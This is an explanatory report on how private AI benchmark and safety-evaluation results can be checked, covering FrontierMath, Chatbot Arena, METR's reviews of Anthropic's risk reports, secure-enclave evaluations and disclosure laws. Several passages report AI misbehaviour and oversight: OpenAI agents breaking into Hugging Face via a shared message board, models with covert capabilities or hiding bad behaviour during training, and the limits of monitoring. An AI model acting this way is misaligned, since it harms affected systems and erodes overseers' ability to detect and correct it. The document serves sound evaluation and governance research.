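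In January 2025 Epoch added that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out portion of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would keep. Epoch was still finishing that portion, so nobody could have used it to check the December score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score was legitimate but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

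A held-out set of 50 problems can catch only crude cheating. If a model scores about 25%, the difference between its scores on 250 ordinary problems and 50 held-out ones has a standard error of 6.7 points, so Epoch could reliably detect only a gap of about 19 points or more, assuming the two groups are equally hard. The check would catch a model that had memorised the solutions, but could easily miss one that had gained 5 points from training on similar problems. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians to solve the held-out problems, since it had the questions.

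In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power, or a different selection of problems. An earlier version of the set had 180 problems, while Epoch's test used 290. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had shown in December. OpenAI had said at the launch that its best result took a lot of computing power, but readers couldn't tell how much of the score depended on it. The gap between OpenAI's result and Epoch's is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it does show that two tests with the same name, both run honestly, can give very different results.

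### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings and publicly ranks the models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the model developer Cohere, reported that a few large companies could test many private variants there and publish only the one they chose. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

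Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all data on the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They then trained a small model on mixtures with and without this data. Its win rate on a test built from Arena questions was 23.5% without the data and 49.9% with it.

The site's operators replied that their policy of testing unreleased models was public and that any developer could use it. They argued that a company isn't treated unfairly when another submits more variants. They saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't use. They also disputed some of the paper's figures and said that a released model keeps collecting new votes, which correct for a lucky start.

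The operators are right about luck. After 1,000 votes against equally good opponents, ignoring ties, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good variants will look about 22 points better than it is, so it will appear to win 53% of its matches when it really wins half. If that variant then collects 9,000 more votes, only about 2 of those 22 points remain.

New votes don't correct for a model that a company has adapted to the voters. If a company learns from testing 27 variants that people on the site like cheerful answers with plenty of formatting, it can build a model that earns a high rating there without being any better at the work its customers need. Meta's highly ranked Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public placed 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer,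 and changed their rules.

### Evaluators that also sell training data

A company that keeps its tasks secret can prevent labs from training on them, but it may have reasons to favour a lab. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) criticised the private leaderboards of companies such as Scale AI, which sold training data to labs whose models it ranked. Such a company has an incentive to design tests that suit its clients. Bansal and Maini proposed that evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests and separate the people who make training data from those who run tests.

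They were also worried about evaluators who act in good faith. If the same annotators write a lab's training examples and later judge its model, they may prefer the model because it writes the way they do. To simulate this, Bansal and Maini had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the annotators of two companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged both copies on 805 new questions, and 803 of the comparisons produced a preference:

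| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Changing the judge moved 93 preferences, or 11.6% of the total. When the researchers converted the results to ratings like Chatbot Arena's, the first copy scored 44 points lower with Claude as the judge.

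They calculated a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. Both percentages come from the same 93 preferences divided by different totals, so the difference doesn't reflect how the two models judge, as they suggested it might. The experiment also can't show which judge was closer to the truth. Claude's answers may have been better training material, in which case GPT-4o's near-tie was the more biased verdict. Two language models are also a rough substitute for hundreds of human annotators, who would have more varied tastes.

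The conflict of interest doesn't depend on the simulation, though. Maini himself was affiliated with DatologyAI, which sells data curation, and he said so at the top of the article. Readers can account for such an interest only if the evaluator discloses it.

### From a score to a claim of safety

Labs also use test results to argue that a model isn't too dangerous to release. This requires the extra step of deciding which score would be dangerous. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, examined reports on models from spring 2025 and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually left this step out.

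OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and on the others it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 below its danger threshold, or what result would have crossed it. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

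Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already measured 0.51 for the older version. That was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two versions. Outside researchers also repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with a better setup, and one score rose from 5% to 100%.

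Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, because a model that passes 10% of the time can probably be improved quickly. Such a model has a 65% chance of passing under that rule. Allowing several attempts is fair when testing hacking, because a hacker can tell which attempt worked. It is less fair when testing laboratory instructions, because someone following them may not find out whether they worked until much later, and each failure uses up time and materials.

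Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he had picked the worst examples of weak testing, because the reports contained too little for a systematic comparison. One reader replied that high thresholds could be reasonable, because the tests of the time didn't require a model to work for long periods or learn as it went, as people do in real projects. If so, a model could beat experts on short questions and still be of little help. A company that believes this could say so and explain what would change its mind. That is most of what Stein-Perlman asked for, and he thought that part should be easy.

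### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has since published longer arguments. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period to 15 July, consists of numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed. Others concern how likely the models are to have harmful tendencies, and whether monitoring and other safeguards would limit the damage. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low". It had rated that risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

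Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all METR researchers, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had left out of the public version. They ran no tests and described their review as relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their agreement therefore gives little assurance about the next model, because their main reason would be weaker for a more capable model.

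Jurkovic and colleagues changed one of their judgements after reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version and included only in the internal one. They then thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have viewed the monitoring too favourably, even if every sentence in that version was accurate.

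Reviewers with access can at least tell the public when this happens. In an earlier case, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compared the public and unredacted versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

METR published two more reviews in November, after getting much wider access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe by automating research, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed that threshold since its previous report, which makes the two risk reports harder to compare. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic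 redacted it. METR had negotiated the right to say so and listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) questioned how far the public can rely on METR, arguing that it is too small, too close to Anthropic, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compared this with the rules for financial auditors, which would require an auditor in that position to step aside.

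METR's public record suggests that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. However, Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. The reviewers state at the top that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions, but readers may never hear of reviews that a company does veto.

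### When secrecy protects the public

The best reason to hide a safety test is that its tasks would help somebody do harm. A test of whether a model can assist with a biological weapon might ask why a step in growing a virus had failed, and the answer key would be a troubleshooting guide. A cybersecurity test may contain a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. A criminal could learn which model to use, and for what, even from a list of the questions a model answered correctly.

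The same applies to some descriptions of safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers use a confidential annex to tell regulators about their defences against dishonest employees, because the details could show such employees how to get around them.

Labs withhold much more than this reason justifies. A lab can publish the number of virology questions, how experts scored on them, how many attempts the model had, and which score would have triggered stronger safeguards, without publishing any of the questions. Stein-Perlman's complaints were mostly about this kind of information.

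Companies also redact for commercial reasons. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic said it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. For the November assessment, it told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster AI research is dangerous, this is partly a safety reason, but a company would also want to hide such information from its competitors. A reader who can't see the text can't tell which motive mattered more.

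Some important facts have nothing to do with dangerous tasks. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's classifiers, which block requests for help with biological weapons, didn't run on 133 million conversations with its contractors over about eleven months. A published test of how well the classifiers recognise such requests wouldn't have revealed this, because the problem was where Anthropic had switched them on. The public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in the August report.

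### What the law requires

Three sets of rules bear on these reports as of December 2026. California's SB 53 has applied since January. New York's RAISE Act, whose text is now substantially the same, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and those that don't sign must show it in another way.

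| | Who chooses the tests? | What must the developer publish? | Who may see the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer, within standards set by the code | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk | The European AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Its safety framework, and summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services gets confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
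| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | Much the same as in California | A state office gets the corresponding reports |

The two state laws put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test for them, and then follow that plan. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer could comply by choosing an easy test, reporting the result accurately and following its own weak rule.

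SB 53 makes the published results somewhat more credible. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires developers to say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

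The lack of a minimum standard has already caused an argument. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin said the new document contained no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

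The EU code asks for more. Signatories must assess particular risks, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks, and must test models with enough skill and computing power to bring out what they can do. In most cases they must also involve independent evaluators. They must tell the AI Office how they use a model internally, including to develop or evaluate other models. Signatories still choose the individual tasks, and the AI Office can judge whether those tasks were adequate. The public can't, since it may get only a summary.

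Governments keep tests secret too. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but decided not to release it publicly, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Officials may have had good security reasons, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from judging the standard or whether a model met it.

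### If a limit depends on a private measurement

Many proposals for governing AI would require a developer to act once its model reaches a certain capability. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, notes that such rules rely on accurate evaluations. A dispute in late 2026 showed that even a simple measurement can be hard to agree on.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Labs would promise not to pass a limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He published OpenAI's own figures to start the process. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

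For a text of $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}),$$

and a lower number means better predictions. Researchers also call it log-perplexity. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, seven weeks bring as much progress as a year used to. But OpenAI measured it on a held-out part of its own codebase, which nobody else can inspect. Outsiders can't check whether newer models simply trained on more code that resembles it.

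Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published its loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was more doubtful about using it as a limit, partly because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training.

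OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss would have treated the two models the same. It would also give labs a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Labs could also use the wait to develop better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

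A limit on pre-training perplexity would also give labs close to it a reason to prefer tests that make their models look weak, whereas labs seeking customers benefit from tests that make their models look strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example, in which a lab builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite and it would seem hopeless at predicting text.

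Auditors would notice that trick, but other changes might have innocent explanations. One is a change in how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a 12-byte passage a total probability of 1 in 4,096. The first divides it into three tokens and the second into four:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | 2.77 | 0.69 |
| Second model | 4 | 2.08 | 0.69 |

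They predict the passage equally well, but a limit of 2.5 per token would allow the first but not the second. Measuring per byte solves this problem, but Larsen and colleagues also mention changes to the training objective, where it may be unclear what counts as cheating. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party decides such cases, and they think a shared dataset for all labs would be easy to build.

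Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU presumes a systemic risk above $10^{25}$. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. He also disclosed that public estimates had typically been too high. If his figure covers every stage of training, those models are not frontier models under either state law, but outsiders who relied on the public estimates would have thought that some of them were.

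## Checking private evaluations without publishing them

The best way to check a private score is to have someone independent rerun the test. A lab that reports 68% on its own coding set could invite a reviewer to do this, but the reviewer would see both the model and the tasks. If an outside evaluator wrote the tasks, the tasks and the lab's model still have to be on the same computer, and whoever controls it can usually see both.

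### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to hide and $R_E$ what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to hide and $R_M$ what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem exists when

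$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset,$$

or in words, when each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

To find out how much harm a model could do, an evaluator benefits from having a version without safeguards, the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, and perhaps the weights (the model's parameters). Owners guard all of these, since the weights are expensive to produce and researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's design. The evaluator also needs to know which version it is testing, because a company could submit one version and sell another. The owner could solve this more easily, by giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works.

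If the owner lends out a model without safeguards, it wants to be sure that the evaluators stay within agreed limits. The simplest way to check is to read what they type, which reveals the test questions even though the owner doesn't need the questions themselves.

Evaluators may also want to hide how they score. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official US emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched the emission controls accordingly. They suggest Volkswagen needed to know the test procedure in detail to do this so precisely. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place.

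Most outside evaluators send their prompts to the developer's servers and, like a lab testing a rival's model, can't verify that the developer deletes them. For this reason, the makers of the reasoning test ARC-AGI ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private tasks. Evaluators also have little bargaining power while testing is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse to be tested.

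Hiding a test from the developer can make the test worse. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can instead tell evaluators more about the model. The evaluators may still waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they stay more independent. Another option is to use a neutral intermediary who sees everything. This needs no new technology, but both sides have to trust the intermediary, and the developer has to give up some control.

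### Private tasks, public design

A lab could also keep a benchmark's content secret and publish its design, as Truong, Wang and colleagues propose in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* The content includes the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design is a definition of the ability being tested, with evidence that the scores measure it.

For a set of refund tasks, a company would keep the complaints, the mock database and the grader's code private. It would publish its definition of a well-handled refund, the types of complaint it included, and evidence such as a comparison between agents' scores and their results with real customers. A reader could then object, without seeing any of the tasks, that the set has no complaints from people who write poor English.

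The SAT, the US college admissions test, already works roughly this way. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI tests are harder to protect because a developer whose servers process a test can keep an exact copy, while a student remembers a few questions. Truong and colleagues therefore say that owners must keep replacing private tasks.

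Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about scoring rules, which they list as content to hide but elsewhere want published. A good reason to hide them comes from an economic model they cite, in which people who don't know which of two sets of weights will apply spread their effort across several goals instead of concentrating on one. There is also a good reason to publish them, since a reader can't interpret a score of 68% without knowing whether it includes partial credit or counts the best of several attempts. A lab could publish those rules while hiding the answer key, and disclose the scoring weights after the test.

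The proposal addresses part of the case for full openness, because outsiders can challenge the definition and the evidence. It also keeps the tasks secret, which is what people who worry about contamination most want. Supporters of full openness would still prefer to publish everything and keep adding new tasks. They have a point about errors, since it took outsiders with access to the tasks to find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro. Another drawback of the proposal is that publishing the design shows competitors which abilities a lab is working on.

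### Fixing a set in advance

A cryptographic hash can help show that a lab gave two models the same tasks, which a published design can't show. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters for SHA-256, a common hash function). The same file always produces the same string, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

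Before testing, the lab puts its tasks, graders and scoring rules into one file, adds a long random number and publishes the file's hash. Months later, it gives the file to an auditor, who computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the lab hasn't changed the file since it published the hash.

The random number prevents people from guessing the answer key and checking their guesses against the hash. An answer key for 20 questions with four options each has about 1.1 trillion possible versions. Without the random number, a computer that hashed a billion of them per second would find the right one within about 18 minutes.

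This check would expose a lab that quietly removed 50 tasks its model had failed. Honest repairs also change the hash, so a lab that fixes a grader should publish a new hash and report scores on both versions. A lab could still cheat by publishing hashes of ten sets and later reporting only its best result, unless it had promised in advance to report all ten.

The hash doesn't show that the tasks are any good, that the lab ran them properly or that the model had never seen them. A lab could train the model on the whole set, then publish the hash and still pass the auditor's check.

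A lab can let an auditor judge an evaluation set's quality without seeing all of it by hashing each task separately, each with its own random number. The auditor then picks some tasks at random, and the lab has to reveal those exact tasks. As with a lab's own reviews, a few dozen tasks are usually enough to show whether a set has many faults. After retiring the set, the lab can publish all of it so that anyone can check it against the old hashes. Hashing takes almost no computing, so the main expense is the auditor's time.

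### The August 2026 pilot

Hashes also help an outsider test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Google DeepMind and several partners tried this method in August 2026 with a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

The test ran in a secure enclave, where the chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This process, called attestation, lets a customer confirm that a remote computer is running the expected program before sending it any data.

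An enclave protects one customer from a cloud company, but in a model test, two parties need to keep secrets from each other. This is simple if both can read the program. For example, two millionaires who want to know who is richer can agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, reports the winner and deletes everything. But in a model test, each side may also have to supply code that it wants to hide.

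Trask and colleagues reasoned that even secret code consists of basic operations that aren't secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Each side can black out the sensitive parts of its code, and software checks that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator then knows the hidden code can't leak the evaluator's prompts, even without knowing what the code does.

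Google supplied the model and the cloud computer, and the non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, ran one test using reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered topics such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

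The procedure has six steps:

1. The two sides agree to a test, and one of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this gives it is to switch the enclave off.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and compares it with the expected value.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange fake versions of the model and the test to practise on.
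4. Each side uploads its real model or prompts through an encrypted connection, along with its code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should get them, and shuts down.

AVERI decrypted Gemini's answers, and AVERI staff graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and neither evaluator saw the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that two organisations could run such a test, but not how Gemini performed.

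### What the evaluators still had to trust

In the pilot, the evaluators couldn't inspect all of the code or check all of it against the approved list, although the design relied on those checks to guarantee that the prompts couldn't leak. Google's model used some proprietary code, and replacing it with open-source code would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation.

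The attestation had two other gaps. First, outsiders can't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its public source code, because the build process uses private signing keys. They have to rely on Google's published values and an outside check of the build process. Second, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

An enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together against the customer. In this pilot, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, so it had the most obvious use for the prompts and ran the computer that protected them. There is no sign that Google tried to read them. But its announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports only the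 weaker claim that Google couldn't see them if its uninspected code and verification services worked as it said they did.

A perfect enclave would stop prompts from leaking during the test, but it wouldn't stop a lab from training on similar prompts beforehand. Google could have trained Gemini this way, even though the MLCommons prompts were new to every model. An enclave also doesn't make the test a good one. MLCommons warns that a good AILuminate result doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the benchmark found no critical weaknesses.

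Customers may also get a different version of the model from the one in the enclave. A possible remedy is to prove which version is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on verifying claims about AI, says this seems technically possible with current methods.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they took this figure from Nvidia, which makes the chip, and didn't measure the overhead in the pilot. They say the main costs are the legal agreements and the code review, and give no figure for either. Larger models will also be harder to test. The pilot used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 25 such chips working together in enclaves.

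If the method becomes routine, a lab could use it to test a competitor's model without handing over its own tasks. The competitor would have to agree, though, and might see little benefit in cooperating.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined had tried a simpler version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report that it used only public material, so a leak would have done no harm:

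| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model, standing in for Anthropic's | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model |
| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset | Unused MLCommons prompts, and Singapore's private prompts |
| Model design | Visible to the evaluator | Partly hidden |
| Cloud company | Microsoft, which owned neither the model nor the test | Google, which owned the model |
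| What the participants published | The method and timings | The method |

The trial took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and preparing and approving the computation took almost all the rest. A real test would take far longer to approve, because the trial used GPT-2, which requires little negotiation.

The 2026 pilot was a much more serious test because both sides had something to lose. But the earlier trial handled attestation better. Microsoft and Nvidia checked it, so the evaluator didn't have to rely on the model's supplier. A future test could have both advantages by running a proprietary model on a cloud that belongs to neither side.

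### Other ways to check

A lab or a government could use other methods alongside these. They differ in whether they can show that a lab reported its results honestly, that the model hadn't seen the tasks, and that the test is valid (measures what it is supposed to measure):

| Method | Honest reporting | Contamination | Validity | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public design | No | No | Partly, because outsiders can challenge the definition and evidence | Reveals the lab's priorities |
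| Hash published in advance | Partly, because it exposes later changes to the set | No | Only if an auditor also reads tasks | Auditor's time |
| Secure enclave | Yes, if the evaluator may publish the results | Prevents new leaks, but doesn't reveal earlier exposure | No | Legal work and code review |
| Evaluators inside the company | Yes, for whatever they may examine | Yes, if they can search the training data | Yes, if they can read tasks and transcripts | Staff time, security and some loss of independence |
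| Government tests | Yes, because the lab doesn't grade its own model | Reduces it, if the tasks stay hidden | Depends on the government's tasks | Public money and scarce experts |
| Standard reports | No, but they make omissions visible | No | Partly, if they describe the design | Time to fill them in |

### Letting evaluators in

Outsiders can examine a lab's private tests most thoroughly if the lab lets them in, but the word "access" can mean very different things. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

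| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as word probabilities | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Examine all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the result |

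Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. For example, further training can reveal a skill that a model's safeguards normally hide. Evaluators also need time to fix their own mistakes, since a model may fail a task only because the harness is poor. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods ranged from less than a week to more than 20 working days. The UK institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

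Companies worry about leaks, and an evaluator who works for several of them could carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms and temporary accounts that expire. Enclaves could also help. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells secure computing, describes a design by the think tank Pour Demain that would let auditors record or alter some of a model's internal activity while software limits what they can take away.

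A lab can also limit which questions a review covers. In the summer of 2026, METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. MINT Research reports that the researchers reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so they could establish much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's training had encouraged it.

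Apollo wants outsiders to examine training as well, including intermediate checkpoints, training data and the company's responses to warning signs. It is mainly concerned about models that learn to hide bad behaviour before the final version, and it hopes to carry out such reviews itself. The same access would help reviewers check private scores. If a lab had trained on hundreds of tasks that resemble the test, a reviewer who could search the training data might find them, which would be hard with only the finished model and the test.

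### Governments with their own tests

A government institute can write its own tasks and grade the answers, as Singapore's did, so it doesn't have to trust the lab's score. The US standards agency NIST has long done this for face recognition. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the companies have never seen and publishes the error rates, along with differences between demographic groups.

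This works because the companies hand over their software. AI labs rarely hand over their models. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model to protect a benchmark. Government institutes therefore face the same privacy problem as everyone else. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced in March that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre within NIST, would work with OpenMined on research into this problem.

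Government institutes have no model to sell and can use classified knowledge, for example about weapons, that a private evaluator can't get. But they need enough skilled people to write good tests. They may also keep their methods as secret as companies do, in which case the public has to trust the institute instead of the lab.

### Standard reports

Much of what readers need isn't secret. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reporting system that gathers results from leaderboards, papers and companies into one format. The system flags missing test settings, shows whether the developer or someone else ran the test, and marks where two sources disagree.

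The system also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a reader might see that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" and find in the record that Artificial Analysis reported this figure for the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the test.

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. A single missing setting may hardly affect the result, so these scores aren't necessarily wrong. More worryingly, only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of the groups.

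Reuel and colleagues compared reports on the same tests and found that third parties had reported 16.6% of the reproducibility settings, while developers had reported none. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), says that reports should contain enough information for people to understand the results and use them responsibly.

A form makes some kinds of selective reporting harder, but it can't show whether a lab invented the score. If the form has a field for how many attempts the model had, a lab that counted the best of three has to say so, leave the field blank or make a false statement. Under California's SB 53, a false statement about catastrophic risk could be illegal.

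### Is access enough?

Several leading companies have committed to letting outside evaluators see more of their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure the results are useful. Its title applies to the Google pilot, where AVERI had an unusual degree of access but the public still has no score. It also applies to METR's visit to OpenAI, because METR could not have answered a question outside the agreed scope however long it stayed.

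But evaluators cannot get some evidence without access. METR lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring only after reading examples that the public version of Anthropic's report left out. Access is most useful when the evaluator can choose what to examine and publish what it finds, and when both sides agree beforehand which result would count against the lab.

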